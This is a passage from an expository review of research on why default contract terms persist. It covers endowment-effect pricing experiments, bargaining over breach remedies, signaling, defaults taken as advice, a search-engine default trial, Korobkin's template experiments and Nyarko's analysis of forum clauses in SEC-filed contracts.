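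This way of setting the price gives the seller a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the seller would really accept 3 units, and thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5. If the seller asks for a price *p*, the expected gain is the profit on a sale multiplied by the chance of making one:

(*p* − 3) × (5 − *p*)/5

This is largest when *p* is 4. A buyer has no such motive, because the buyer's figure decides only whether the swap happens, not its price. A buyer who also valued the change at 3 would therefore say 3. The experimenters would record a WTA one-third higher than the WTP, although both players valued the clause equally.

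To remove the motive, Marcin and Nicklisch had the other 17 students trade with a computer under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, proposed in 1964. The computer draws a price at random. If the price is at least as high as the seller's stated minimum, the seller swaps and receives the drawn price. Otherwise the seller keeps the sure payment.

Now a seller who would accept 3 gains nothing by saying 4. If the computer draws a price above 4, both answers lead to a sale at that price. If it draws one below 3, neither leads to a sale. If the price falls between 3 and 4, a seller who said 4 misses a profitable sale. Saying 2 risks a sale at a loss. The same reasoning applies to buyers, so everyone does best by answering truthfully.

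The median ratio of WTA to WTP was 1.31 among the students who traded with each other and 1.45 under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. Exaggeration alone could produce a ratio as high as 1.31 in the example above, so the second figure is more important, but it comes from only 17 people. Marcin and Nicklisch found no significant difference between the two versions, though with a group that small they could have detected only a large one. The gap between WTA and WTP was significant for all seven sets of payoffs when students traded with each other and for six under the mechanism. If practice were clearing up confusion, the gap should have shrunk over the rounds, but it did not.

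Even so, some students were clearly confused. In one set, the sure payment was 5 and the bet paid 7 or 3. Anyone who swapped the sure payment for the bet and received 2 units would end up with at least 5, so students who demanded more than 2 were turning down a deal that could not leave them worse off. Three of the seven sets made this mistake possible, and in those sets between 24% and 59% of selling prices and up to 35% of buying prices were too high. When Marcin and Nicklisch removed these answers, the gap remained significant for all three sets in the first version and for two of the three under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. This is a strict check because it removes mainly high selling prices. Confusion seems to explain only part of the gap.

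Marcin and Nicklisch also found that the ratio fell as the gap between the two rules' average values grew. They suggest that people think harder when a choice has larger consequences. This is less certain given the average prices students named when trading with each other in the four sets with the highest stakes.

| Sure payment | Bet | Average advantage of sure payment | Mean WTA | Mean WTP | Difference | Median ratio |
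|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 or 5 | 2.5 | 3.67 | 2.72 | 0.95 | 1.30 |
| 15 | 15 or 10 | 2.5 | 3.68 | 2.82 | 0.86 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 12 or 8 | 0 | 2.48 | 1.77 | 0.71 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 7 or 3 | 0 | 2.61 | 1.71 | 0.90 | 1.49 |

The gap between the two prices, in money, is about as wide in the first two rows as in the last two, so the ratio falls mostly because both prices are higher. The gap, not the ratio, sets the range of costs over which a default survives free bargaining. A clearly better term may still win more often, because the other side's cost is more likely to fall outside that range. But these figures do not show that people with more at stake become less attached to a default.

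The stakes were also small. A difference of 0.9 units is about 22 cents, and students took home €9.10 on average, including a €5 fee for turning up.

The experiment does not show how much of the gap comes from the default itself. Earlier studies of plain lotteries, with no legal story and a similar payment rule, found median ratios between 1.06 and 1.33. Marcin and Nicklisch think the legal setting might explain their higher ratio, but their students priced the loss of a sure payment, while people in the earlier studies sold a bet. Their students also held the favourable rule outright, so the experiment did not test the argument that a default is only an illusory endowment. Their study, published in a journal in 2017, appears to be the most recent paid test of a default contract term as of late 2026.

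### Defaults that stick because the parties disagree

*On the Importance of Default Breach Remedies* (Sloof, Oosterbeek and Sonnemans, 2006) reports an Amsterdam experiment in which 160 students bargained over the remedy for a broken contract. They earned an average of €26 each. A buyer valued a good at 420 points, and a seller's costs were 130. After they agreed on a contract, an outsider offered the seller a random price between 0 and 699. If that price was above 420, the pair gained more in total when the seller broke the contract and sold to the outsider.

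They could choose among four contracts, which the instructions identified only by colour. Each combined a price with a rule about breach.

| Contract | Price | Seller owes for breach | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory delivery | 364 | Breach impossible | 234 | 56 |
| Prohibitive damages | 364 | 336 | 234 | 56 |
| Expectation damages | 340 | 80 | 266 | 80 |
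| No compensation | 140 | 0 | 234 | 56 |

Expectation damages give the buyer the profit that delivery would have brought, here 420 minus 340. A seller who owes that amount breaks the contract only when the outsider offers more than 420, which is exactly when breach increases the joint gain. Both sides expect to earn the most under this contract, so the Coase theorem predicts they will choose it whatever the default is.

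In each of 20 rounds, one student proposed a contract and a partner accepted or rejected it. The default applied if the first student proposed it or if the partner rejected a different contract. Each contract was the default in 400 deals and an alternative in the other 1,200. The published counts give the following rates.

| Contract | Proposed when not the default | Proposed when the default | Governed when not the default | Governed when the default |
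|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory delivery | 10% | 21% | 2% | 46% |
| Prohibitive damages | 20% | 18% | 11% | 42% |
| Expectation damages | 51% | 50% | 40% | 84% |
| No compensation | 18% | 16% | 9% | 43% |

Except for compulsory delivery, making a contract the default hardly changed how often students proposed it. Sellers proposed compulsory delivery in 40% of their turns when it was the default and in 17% otherwise. But every contract governed far more deals when it was the default. When expectation damages was the default, it governed 334 of 400 deals, and students had proposed it in 198 of those. In the other 136, one student proposed a different contract and the partner rejected it, so the default applied.

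Those rejections could also have come from attachment to the default. To check, Sloof and colleagues compared students who faced the same two contracts, but with the default and the proposal swapped. Eight of the twelve comparisons showed no significant difference. In the other four, students chose a contract less often when it was the default. If anything, they tended to go along with a suggestion to switch away from it.

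Disagreement kept the defaults in place. When compulsory delivery was the default, buyers proposed expectation damages 98 times, and sellers refused 37 times. When expectation damages was the default, sellers proposed compulsory delivery 52 times, and buyers refused 50 times. A seller who prefers compulsory delivery and a buyer who prefers expectation damages will end up with whichever of the two is the default, even if neither changes their mind, because each can block the other's proposal.

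The partners disagreed even though both sides expected to earn most from expectation damages. After the 20 rounds, the students ranked the four contracts for one more round with five times the usual stakes. No contract was the default in this round, and the two partners' rankings together set the chance that each contract would apply. Only 68% of buyers and 48% of sellers put expectation damages first. Attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured separately, explained little of this.

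Sloof and colleagues suggest that sellers feared regret, because expectation damages are never the seller's best contract in hindsight. The seller would have earned more from the higher price under compulsory delivery if the outsider's offer turned out low, and more from a contract with no compensation if it turned out high. But the researchers did not measure regret, so this explanation remains a guess.

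The rankings also help test the preference-exogeneity assumption, because each student had by then spent 20 rounds under a single default. The rankings did not differ significantly between defaults, which is some evidence against a lasting change in preferences, though not strong, since only 20 buyers and 20 sellers experienced each default. Also, if a default made a contract slightly more valuable to someone, their ranking would change only if two contracts had been nearly tied. The price gap that Marcin and Nicklisch measured could therefore exist without affecting the rankings.

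The design made defaults especially likely to stick because a student who rejected a proposal still had a contract, whereas a firm that rejects a proposal may lose the deal. Sloof and colleagues chose this rule partly to give defaults a fair chance to matter, and they accept that defaults might matter less if disagreement meant no contract or if bargaining lasted longer. However, they cite an experiment on ownership in which the consequences of disagreement made little difference to the basic result. The students also could not adjust the price to win a partner over, as real negotiators can. The design most closely resembles a case the researchers describe, in which two parties have agreed on a price and are drafting the breach clause.

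Even so, the experiment suggests that a default's survival is not a reliable sign of approval. A lawmaker who saw only the signed contracts would find expectation damages in 84% of them and might conclude that nearly everyone wanted the term, when only half of the students had proposed it. Compulsory delivery appeared in 46% of contracts when it was the default, although the students proposed it in only 21% of deals. The choice of default also affected how much the pairs stood to gain, because any contract other than expectation damages reduced a pair's expected joint gain from 346 points to 290.

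### Agents and firms

Companies bargain through employees and lawyers, who may not feel the attachment that people feel to their own vacation time. Sunstein notes that nobody expects a hardware store to be attached to its hammers, but he considers it an open question whether employers treat legal rights the same way.

Arlen, Spitzer and Talley (2002), in *Endowment Effects Within Corporate Agency Relationships*, had people act as agents of a firm and trade mugs for cash with it. They found no significant endowment effect. A further experiment suggested that people who think of themselves as agents see a good mainly as something to exchange. However, these agents were trading mugs on their own behalf, not contract terms for a client. Korobkin's students also played agents and did show a gap, but they expected the client to judge their advice.

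Responsibility may explain the difference. Arlen and Tontrup (2015) tested its influence in *Does the Endowment Effect Justify Legal Intervention?* Each participant drew a ticket marked heads or tails, which paid €8 if it matched a coin toss. They could exchange it for the opposite ticket and receive 25 cents. Few people did, even though both tickets had the same chance of winning. Expected regret probably explains this, as in Bar-Hillel and Neter's experiment with lottery tickets.

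In another version, an agent decided whether to exchange the ticket, and the participant could veto the decision. Most participants let the exchange stand, though they had no reason to think the agent knew more about the coin. Participants who only learned what someone else's agent had decided were no more willing to trade than people with no agent. When hiring an agent was optional, many participants hired one, even though it kept them in the laboratory for another ten minutes. Voting, which also divides responsibility, led most participants to trade as well.

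These results favour regret over loss aversion as the cause. Chapman, Dean and colleagues provide less direct support. In a paid survey of American adults, they found that the size of a person's endowment effect was unrelated to their loss aversion. Arlen and Tontrup go further and conclude that the endowment effect rarely justifies legal intervention, because people usually trade through institutions that let them share responsibility.

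That conclusion depends on the agents' incentives. In the coin-toss experiment, agents received €2 if they exchanged the ticket and nothing if they kept it, so almost all exchanged it. A company's lawyer often has the opposite incentive, because the lawyer earns the same fee whichever clause applies and can defend the standard one more easily. An agent who takes responsibility for the decision may spare the client regret, but may then avoid change in the client's place. Defaults should therefore matter least where agents earn money by closing deals, and more where one person has to answer for departing from the standard term. None of these experiments tested this prediction with working lawyers or managers and the clauses they handle every day.

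Showing that firms are immune would not be enough either, because one side's attachment can keep a default in place, as it did with the miller and the carrier. If two extra weeks of vacation cost a law firm $10,000, the firm would not pay the $13,000 that Sunstein's median student would demand to give them up, or sell them for the $6,000 that the median student would pay to get them.

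## Telling a changed preference from the other reasons a default sticks

Several things can make a default stick without changing what people want. One is disagreement, which kept many defaults in place in the Amsterdam experiment. For Sunstein, a central question is whether a sticky employment rule reflects a change in workers' values or something else, such as confusion. The remedy depends on the answer. A shorter waiver form will let workers drop a term they keep only because the current form is long, but it will change little if they have come to value the term.

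### Why a large effect does not reveal its cause

The neighboring states of New Jersey and Pennsylvania both began letting drivers limit their right to sue after a car accident in return for cheaper insurance. New Jersey drivers had the limited right unless they asked for the full one, while Pennsylvania drivers had the full right, at a higher price, unless they asked for the limited one. About 75% of Pennsylvanians kept the full right, but only 20% of New Jersey drivers bought it, according to a 1993 article by Eric Johnson and colleagues cited in *The default pull* (Dhingra, Gorn and colleagues, 2012).

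If drivers in the two states were otherwise alike, 20% would take the full right under either rule and 25% would take the limited one. The other 55% would take whichever their state made the default, and the comparison doesn't show why. Some may have thrown the form away unread. Others may have meant to fill it in but never did, or assumed the state had picked the sensible option. Others may have felt that the right to sue was theirs and disliked giving it up. All of these would raise the Pennsylvania figure and lower the New Jersey one. Drivers also weren't randomly assigned to states, so differences in premiums or in how insurers described the choice could account for part of the gap.

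Collecting more comparisons of this kind helps only a little. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) pooled 58 studies with about 74,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. Effects were larger in studies where the default seemed to carry a recommendation or to represent the status quo. But those studies also differed in subject, setting and participants, so the pattern suggests possible causes but can't isolate them.

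To identify the cause, an investigator needs an observation that the explanations predict differently.

| Why people keep or follow the default | What this predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Changing it takes effort | Fewer people keep it as changing gets easier | Make both options equally easy and have everyone choose |
| They cannot tell which option is better | Good information changes what they choose | Explain both options free of charge |
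| They never think about it | Many choose differently once someone asks them | Send a reminder without making the change easier |
| They fear that proposing a change looks bad | They want the change but do not propose it | Ask each side privately, or have a third party raise the matter |
| They read the default as advice | The effect depends on who set the default and why | Tell people that a coin toss decided it |
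| They have learned to like what they use | Their preference changes only after use | Compare people before and after a trial, with no default |
| The default directs their thinking | It also influences people who reject it | Look at what those people choose instead, then change the default and ask again |

### Effort and missing information

*Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2020) separates two costs of leaving a default. Mechanical costs are the effort of making the change, such as drafting a clause or ticking a box. Information costs are the effort of finding out whether the change is worthwhile. A new employee can change a retirement contribution by ticking a box, but choosing the right rate means estimating income and spending over a lifetime.

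If people stick with a default only because switching takes effort, they should stop favoring it when both options take the same effort. Merely making the switch easier is a weaker test, because procrastinators can put off a five-minute task for years.

Information costs are harder to diagnose because they can lead people either to keep a default or to opt out of it. Suppose an employee guesses that a different contribution rate would be worth $100 more to her. Changing the rate would take $10 worth of effort, and finding out whether her guess is right would cost $500. The research is too expensive, so she changes the rate without it, expecting to gain $90. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar call this uninformed opt-out.

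They report that about 60% of employees left a default of saving nothing, and that a similar share left a default of saving 3% of pay. They think much of this opting out was uninformed. So when most people leave a default, we may learn as little about their considered wishes as when most people keep it.

When people keep a default because they lack information, the remedy is to give them that information. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar cite an experiment in Afghanistan by Joshua Blumenstock, Michael Callen and Tarek Ghani, in which employees became substantially more likely to leave a default savings rate after a financial consultation. A lack of information explains this better than a settled preference for the default rate, although a meeting about savings also serves as a reminder.

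### Fear of sending a bad signal

Ben-Shahar and Pottow (2006) argue in *On the Stickiness of Default Rules* that a party may keep a default it dislikes, even if a new clause costs nothing to draft, because an unusual proposal makes the other side suspicious. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein had made the related point in 1993 that someone who asks to vary a default may seem more likely than expected to insist on their legal rights later.

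This can block a change that would benefit both sides. Suppose the law makes carriers fully liable for delays, and 20 carriers in 100 are careless. Delays cost a customer an average of 4 shillings a shipment with a careful carrier and 20 with a careless one. Handling claims costs any carrier another 2 shillings a shipment. A careful carrier would therefore pay up to 6 shillings a shipment to escape liability, and a customer who knew the carrier was careful would accept anything above 4, so they could agree on 5.

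But the customer does not know. Suppose that 10 of the 20 careless carriers ask to limit their liability, and only 8 of the 80 careful ones do. A customer who receives such a request should expect to lose

(8 × 4 + 10 × 20)/18 ≈ 12.9 shillings.

The customer will demand a discount of about 13 shillings, which is more than twice what a careful carrier can afford, so careful carriers learn not to ask for a different term. Once only careless carriers ask, the customer will demand 20 shillings. The careful carriers now keep the default, although all of them would still like to replace it and their customers would agree if they knew these carriers were careful.

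The signaling explanation applies only when one side knows something that the other does not. It cannot account for the gap that Marcin and Nicklisch found, because both players in their experiment knew that the chance of a late delivery was 50%. In real negotiations, a mediator could ask each side privately what it would pay or accept for the change. If most parties want the change but few propose it, fear of the signal is a likely cause. The explanation also predicts that a departure from the default will spread quickly once it becomes common, because a request that nearly everyone makes reveals little about any one party.

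### Reading the default as advice

People may also take a default as a hint about what they ought to do. In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving and concluded that defaults work partly because they can reveal policymakers' attitudes.

A later study, *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, replicated three of these experiments with 602 Americans. Participants who were more willing to donate their organs were more likely to think that enrolment should be the default. When participants learned which default a policymaker had chosen, they inferred whether the policymaker wanted people to enrol. This inference is reasonable, because people who favour donation do tend to choose the default that promotes it.

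The repeat study added a version in which the policymaker set no default. Participants' views of this policymaker were closer to their views of one who left people out by default than to their views of one who enrolled them. Automatic enrolment therefore seems to convey more of an opinion than leaving people out. If the same holds for contracts, a law that makes carriers pay for every loss will look more like a recommendation than one that leaves each loss with whoever suffers it.

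These results concern what people infer from a default, but people can see a default as a recommendation without following it. The direct test is to tell people that the default was chosen arbitrarily, for instance by a coin toss, and see how much of its effect on their choices remains. Another test is to vary who sets the default. If people follow it as advice, it should have more effect when it comes from a trusted regulator than from the company on the other side of the contract, whereas the effort of changing it is the same in both cases.

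### Defaults that influence people who reject them

Most explanations of stickiness concern people who keep the default. Dhingra and colleagues tested whether a default also influences people who depart from it. They had 82 students at the University of Pennsylvania divide 10 points between themselves and an anonymous stranger in each of four rounds. A point was worth 25 cents, so each student had a total of $10 to divide. After the last round, the experimenters chose half the students at random and carried out their decisions.

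In each round, the screen listed 13 possible divisions in a new order. In three rounds, the software had already selected the one at the top, as if by accident. The preselected division gave the student all 10 points in one round, five in another and none in a third. In the remaining round, nothing was preselected. Students saw these four versions in different orders, and which version came first made a large difference.

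| Division selected in advance in round one | Students | Average amount given over all four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 22 | $1.47 |
| None | 19 | $2.09 |
| Split equally | 21 | $2.71 |
| Give everything | 20 | $3.14 |

Students whose default was "give everything" rarely kept it. Many split the points equally instead, about as often as students whose default was an equal split. Dhingra and colleagues suggest that a default prompts people to consider whether they want it. In their account, a student who considers giving everything away thinks of reasons to be generous, and although she rejects the extreme option, she finds an equal split more appealing than before. They call this the default pull. Effort cannot explain it, because these students had to search the list for a different option.

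The effect also outlasted the default. The default option changed from round to round, but students mostly repeated their earlier choices, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.71 between first-round choices and later ones. This comes closer than Korobkin's experiment to showing a preference shift, because the experimenters removed the first default and asked again. However, all the rounds took place in a single session, and students may have wanted to be consistent.

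The results under the generous defaults differed clearly from those under the selfish one, but less clearly from those with no default. Going by the published figures, a gap as large as the one between "give everything" and no default would arise by chance a little less than one time in ten.

Dhingra and colleagues also rule out too quickly the possibility that students took the default as advice. They point out that only 3 of 37 students thought the preselected option had influenced them. But when they asked another 26 why an option was already selected, 18 suggested that the experimenter might be trying to influence them. The paper also argues that people are unaware of what shapes their choices, so the students' denials are weak evidence about the cause.

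Steffel, Williams and Pogacar provide better evidence on this point. In seven experiments, they told consumers how a default was meant to influence them. The disclosure affected how fair people thought the default was but did not weaken its influence. We might expect someone who followed the default only because it looked like impartial advice to grow wary once told. Steffel and colleagues think defaults lead people to dwell on reasons for choosing the default, and that people do not know how to correct for this.

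### Inattention and learning in a search-engine trial

Someone who never thinks about a default will keep it regardless of what they want, while someone who has used only one product may keep it because they underrate the others. Either can look like a satisfied customer. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues separated the two causes by paying people to try a rival search engine (*Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, 2026, first released in January 2025).

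In March and April 2024, the researchers recruited American adults through an online survey panel and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches on a computer. Of these, 1,461 met the study's conditions and kept the extension for the full two months. About 96% of them used Google, and the researchers randomly assigned these users to several groups.

| Group | What happened | Bing's share of searches afterwards |
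|---|---|---|
| Control | Learned how to edit bookmarks | 1% |
| Active choice | Chose a search engine and received help setting it up | 2.5% |
| Switch bonus | Received an offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then chose a search engine | 22% |
| Default change | Received an offer of $10 to use Bing for two days, then heard nothing more about it | 40% |

Having to choose a search engine removes effort and inattention as reasons to keep the default, yet it hardly changed what Google users did, so very few of them were staying with Google against their wishes. But when people chose after two weeks with Bing, about a third of those who had switched for the $10 kept Bing. On average, those who took the offer also rated Bing more highly than before, which closed about a third of the gap they had seen between its quality and Google's. When asked why they had stayed with Bing, 66%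 said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

These people may instead have kept Bing only because it had become their status quo by the end of the two weeks. The participants who had used Bing from the start provide a check on this. After being paid to use Google for two weeks, they did 16% of their searches on it, compared with 18% among Bing users who had simply been asked to choose. If two weeks' use were enough to attach people to any search engine, Google should have gained too. But there were only 65 of these Bing users, and two-thirds of them said they used Bing for its rewards programme, which Google does not match.

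Inattention explains much of why Bing did best in the default-change group, where nobody had to choose again. When those who had kept Bing were asked why, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort, while 38% said they wanted to keep it. Using a mathematical model fitted to their data, Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users never reconsider their search engine and that the effort of switching matters very little.

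The difference between 40% and 22% overstates the effect of inattention, because more people accepted the default-change offer. In that group, 81% accepted, compared with 58% in the switch-bonus group, who were offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks. Among those who accepted, Bing's final share was 46% in the default-change group and 35% in the switch-bonus group. This 11-point gap is also an imperfect measure, because the people who accepted two days of Bing probably included some who would have refused two weeks.

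It is less clear what the people who stayed with Bing had learned. For half of those offered $10, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results on each page. This cancelled most of the improvement in their ratings of Bing but lowered its share of searches by only about 3 percentage points, though the true effect could be anywhere from zero to 9 points. If people had stayed mainly because they liked Bing's results, more of them would probably have left when the results got worse, so familiarity may have mattered as much as quality.

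Experiments by Vásquez Duque, in *The Anticompetitive Stickiness of Default Applications*, raise a similar doubt. He recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and gave them a task that required a search engine. Most chose Google when they had to choose. Those who started with Bing or Yahoo as the default tended to try it before switching to Google. Bing's perceived quality rose substantially after people used it, but Yahoo's did not, although both used the same search algorithm. Vásquez Duque suggests that a default may last only if people already regard it as a good product.

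A small change in preferences can also have large effects when people have little reason to prefer one option. In the model, the median user of Google's Chrome browser would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks if they hadn't tried it, and $2.99 if they had. An offer of just $1 had raised Bing's share to 31%, which means many users were close enough to indifferent that a 21-cent difference could matter.

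The cause of stickiness also determines how much harm a new default would do. Allcott and colleagues estimate that making Bing the default in every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points but cost the average user the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would fail to switch back. If browsers started with Bing and later required users to choose, Google's share would fall by 15 points and users would be about as well off as before.

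### Which causes count as a preference shift

A preference shift is a change in what someone wants that outlasts the default. Effort, inattention and the fear of sending a bad signal can make a default stick without changing what people want. They keep people from acting on a wish that people reveal when asked directly and in private. Missing information also leaves people's aims unchanged, but makes them unsure which option serves those aims.

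A default that people take as advice is a borderline case. A worker may want two extra weeks of vacation because she assumes lawmakers had good reasons for granting them. If she loses interest after learning that a coin toss decided the rule, her taste for time off never changed. If she still wants the weeks, advice alone doesn't explain why.

Learning by use and the default pull can both produce a real shift in preference, but a lawmaker should weigh them differently. People who have tried both search engines know more than they did, so their later choice is probably a better guide to what suits them. Dhingra's students learned nothing about the stranger or the money from the option selected on their screen. The generosity it produced is poor evidence that people favour generous terms, because that option just happened to be the one selected.

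The gap between selling and buying prices for contract terms looks more like reluctance to give something up than a lasting change in preference. Marcin and Nicklisch's students changed their prices when the default changed, and the rankings in the Amsterdam experiment showed no clear lasting effect. But no experiment on contract terms has yet removed a default after people had lived with it for months and then measured their preferences again.

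An employer could run such a test on the vacation rule. Suppose chance decides which workers get the extra weeks automatically and which have to ask for them, and that 80% of the first group and 30% of the second end up with them. The employer could then proceed in three steps:

1. After a year, give everyone a form with no default and ask them to choose again. If both groups now choose the weeks equally often, no preference shift has occurred. If 65% and 45% choose them, 20 of the original 50 percentage points have outlasted the default.
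2. Before some of the workers fill in the form, explain that chance decided their default. If the gap among these workers is only 12 points, advice probably accounts for about 8 of the 20.
3. Give the same explanation and form to new employees who have just learned their default but have not yet taken any vacation. A gap among them cannot come from learning by use.

These figures would be rough, because the causes can reinforce one another. The form may not be neutral, since workers who have had the weeks for a year may still see them as theirs. To check for this, the employer could ask both groups what they would choose in a job at another firm, where neither would have anything to give up.

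## Checking the draft and the template as well as the legal rule

A worker deciding whether to waive two weeks of vacation starts from the law. Two companies negotiating a contract more often start from a document, such as a trade association's form, a law firm's template or a draft from one side. That document may reverse the legal default. Anyone who looks only at the law may then attribute terms to the legal default that came from the document, or miss an effect of the default that the document offset.

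### When the form and the law disagree

In *Inertia and Preference in Contract Negotiation*, Korobkin (1998) returned to NextDay and Gifts, Inc. to see which of the two starting points matters. This article reports four versions of the liability scenario and eight of the impossibility scenario, up from two of each in the first article.

In the new liability versions, students read that the companies had agreed to start from a standard contract written by lawyers for the Overnight Delivery Trade Association, to which both belonged. For some students, the form limited NextDay's liability to foreseeable losses, while state law imposed full liability when a contract had no clause on the subject. Gifts, Inc. wanted to remove the clause. For the other students, the form imposed full liability, the law limited it, and NextDay wanted to remove the clause. As before, the students priced the change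 per package.

| Term in the form | Legal default | Students | Average price put on limited liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No form | Limited | 26 | $6.96 |
| No form | Full | 28 | $4.46 |
| Limited | Full | 33 | $7.24 |
| Full | Limited | 25 | $4.08 |

Students who had a form followed it. A gap as large as the $3.16 between the last two rows would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. It does not differ significantly from the $2.50 gap that the law alone produced.

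The result also counters the objection that the phrase "the traditional legal rule" had raised the price of limited liability in the first experiment. In the new versions, the students whose form imposed full liability read that phrase, and they offered the least for limited liability.

Korobkin had first argued that negotiators favour a legal default because they see it as part of the status quo. He now argued that they favour whatever term will apply if they do nothing, and called this the inertia theory. That term is the form's clause if they are negotiating from a form, and the legal rule otherwise. Korobkin cites similar findings from 1992 experiments by the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron. Their participants preferred inaction to action, but showed no significant preference for the status quo when inaction no longer favoured it.

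Korobkin expects a draft prepared by one side to have the same effect, and he advises negotiators to supply the starting document. He did not test this. The form he tested came from an organization both companies belonged to, and a lawyer may be more suspicious of an opponent's draft.

### Why a common clause can be worth more

The students may also have had a sound business reason to keep the trade association's clause. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Michael Klausner describe such reasons in *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting* (1997), their paper on why companies use boilerplate, the standard wording that lawyers copy from one contract to the next.

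Learning benefits come from past use of a clause. Courts have already ruled on its meaning, and lawyers know how to work with it. Network benefits come from other companies using the clause during the life of the contract, which leads to more rulings and more lawyers who understand it.

Korobkin puts the argument in symbols. Suppose clause A is worth *X* to a company and clause B is worth *Y*, leaving other users aside. If B is the standard clause, common use adds *Z* to its value. The company should choose B whenever

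*Z* > *X* − *Y*.

For example, a carrier might expect clause A to save it $3 more per package than clause B. If B's settled meaning saves $4 per package in legal costs, the carrier should choose B. It would choose A if the legal costs were equal, so its underlying preference has not changed.

To test this explanation, Korobkin varied the scenario in which NextDay might be excused when delivery became impossible. Some students learned that the default had changed only last year. Others learned that most shipping contracts, including most of NextDay's own, replaced the default. The last group learned that NextDay's insurer would charge $75,000 a year more without the excuse, so they knew exactly what it was worth.

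| What students learned | Price to give up the excuse | Price to gain the excuse | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The default only | $188,000 | $56,000 | 3.4 |
| The default changed last year | $139,000 | $31,000 | 4.5 |
| Most contracts replace the default | $63,000 | $20,000 | 3.2 |
| Insurance fixes the cost at $75,000 | $39,000 | $69,000 | 0.6 |

These are geometric means, which reduce the influence of very high answers, so the values in the first row are lower than the plain averages in Korobkin's first article.

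The default's advantage was about as large as before even when the rule was only a year old. This suggests that learning benefits didn't cause the effect, because all the experience was with the old rule. Network benefits could still have explained it, since students might have expected most companies to follow the new rule, but students also favoured the default when they knew that most contracts replaced it.

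The results of the two scenarios are hard to explain by the popularity of the terms. Students preferred a trade form's term to the legal rule in one scenario, and the legal rule to trade practice in the other. In both, they favoured the term that would apply if nobody acted. But the scenarios concerned different clauses, so a better test would use a single clause on which the law, the form and common practice all differ.

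Common practice also had an effect that the ratios don't show. Suppose keeping NextDay fully responsible is worth $100,000 to Gifts, Inc. At the prices in the first row, the default decides the outcome. NextDay would demand $188,000 to give up the excuse, more than Gifts, Inc. would pay, and would offer only $56,000 to gain it, less than Gifts, Inc. would accept. At the prices in the third row, the contract ends up without the excuse under either default. If the default includes the excuse, Gifts, Inc. can buy it out for $63,000, and if the default omits it, NextDay's $20,000 is not enough to add it. Telling negotiators that others routinely change a term may therefore stop the default from deciding the outcome of many deals, even if the ratio between the two prices stays the same.

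The insurance version tested whether fear of regret causes the preference for inaction, since people who know a clause's cost in advance have little to regret. No significant gap remained, but Korobkin warns that the $75,000 figure may simply have given everyone the same number to settle on. More seriously, giving up the excuse cost NextDay $75,000 a year, so a lawyer who sold it for $39,000 would have lost the company money. A few tiny answers can pull down a geometric mean, but some students had evidently misunderstood the question. The result is weak support for the regret explanation.

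### Half a million contracts

American companies that sell securities to the public must file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Many of these contracts lack a choice-of-forum clause, which names the court or arbitrator that will hear any dispute. Without one, a court must decide whether a company's ties to its state are strong enough for the case to go ahead there, and the side that sues may have several courts to choose from. The telephone company Sprint had no such clause in its contracts with its regional partners. When some of them tried to stop a merger, Sprint faced lawsuits in both Delaware and Illinois, and it eventually bought eight of its ten partners.

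*Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts* (Nyarko, 2021) uses text-analysis software to investigate why contracts so often lack a forum clause. An earlier draft (Nyarko, 2019) counts 507,852 contracts that 18,641 companies filed between 2000 and 2016. Only 44% had a forum clause, although 75% specified which state's law applied. Most companies included the clause in some contracts and left it out of others.

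The software learned to recognise the clause from paragraphs Nyarko had labelled by hand. On new paragraphs, it found 94% of the clauses that sent disputes to a court, and 89% of the paragraphs it flagged were such clauses.

The pattern might come from law firms reusing their templates. In 2007, the consulting company Huron bought three businesses under nearly identical contracts, none of which had a forum clause. The sellers had used three different law firms, while Huron had used the same one each time. But Huron itself might have wanted no clause, or the deals might not have needed one. Nyarko took three steps to separate the effect of the template from the effects of the client and the deal.

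1. He paired contracts between the same companies, of the same type and in the same industry. When the same law firm had drafted both, one had a forum clause and the other did not in 13% to 23% of pairs, depending on the statistical model. A change of law firm added 15 to 23 percentage points. A change of general counsel, the company's own chief lawyer, added six points at most.
2. He looked at law firms that had collapsed. A client might pick a firm because it likes the firm's contracts, but a collapse forces the client to leave for other reasons. Clients' contracts still changed when the firm did. He also followed 49 partners to their new firms and found that those who changed their practice on forum clauses kept their clients about as often as those who did not.
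3. He identified who had written the first draft. For contracts between two law firms, he compared the opening tenth of the text with contracts that each firm had written without the other in the previous year. If one firm had an almost identical contract and the other did not, the first had very probably supplied the draft. When that firm's template had a forum clause, so did 87% of the final contracts. When it did not, only 15% did. The other firm's usual practice made no measurable difference.

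The third step is the most informative because it shows that lawyers who normally include the clause accept drafts without it. However, Nyarko could identify a law firm in only 105,746 contracts, about a fifth of the total. Of these, 74% had a forum clause, which implies that only about 36% of the rest did. The evidence about templates therefore comes from the contracts where the clause is more common, and we can infer much less from it about the larger group, where the clause is usually missing.

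Nyarko also checked whether law firms responded to changes in the law. From 2011 the Supreme Court narrowed the range of places where a company could be sued, and in 2013 it made forum clauses easier to enforce. Both changes gave companies more reason to include a forum clause, but use of the clauses did not rise above the earlier trend. Most of the Court's decisions did not concern contracts, so some lawyers may have seen little reason to react.

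### A law firm's habit is not a client's wish

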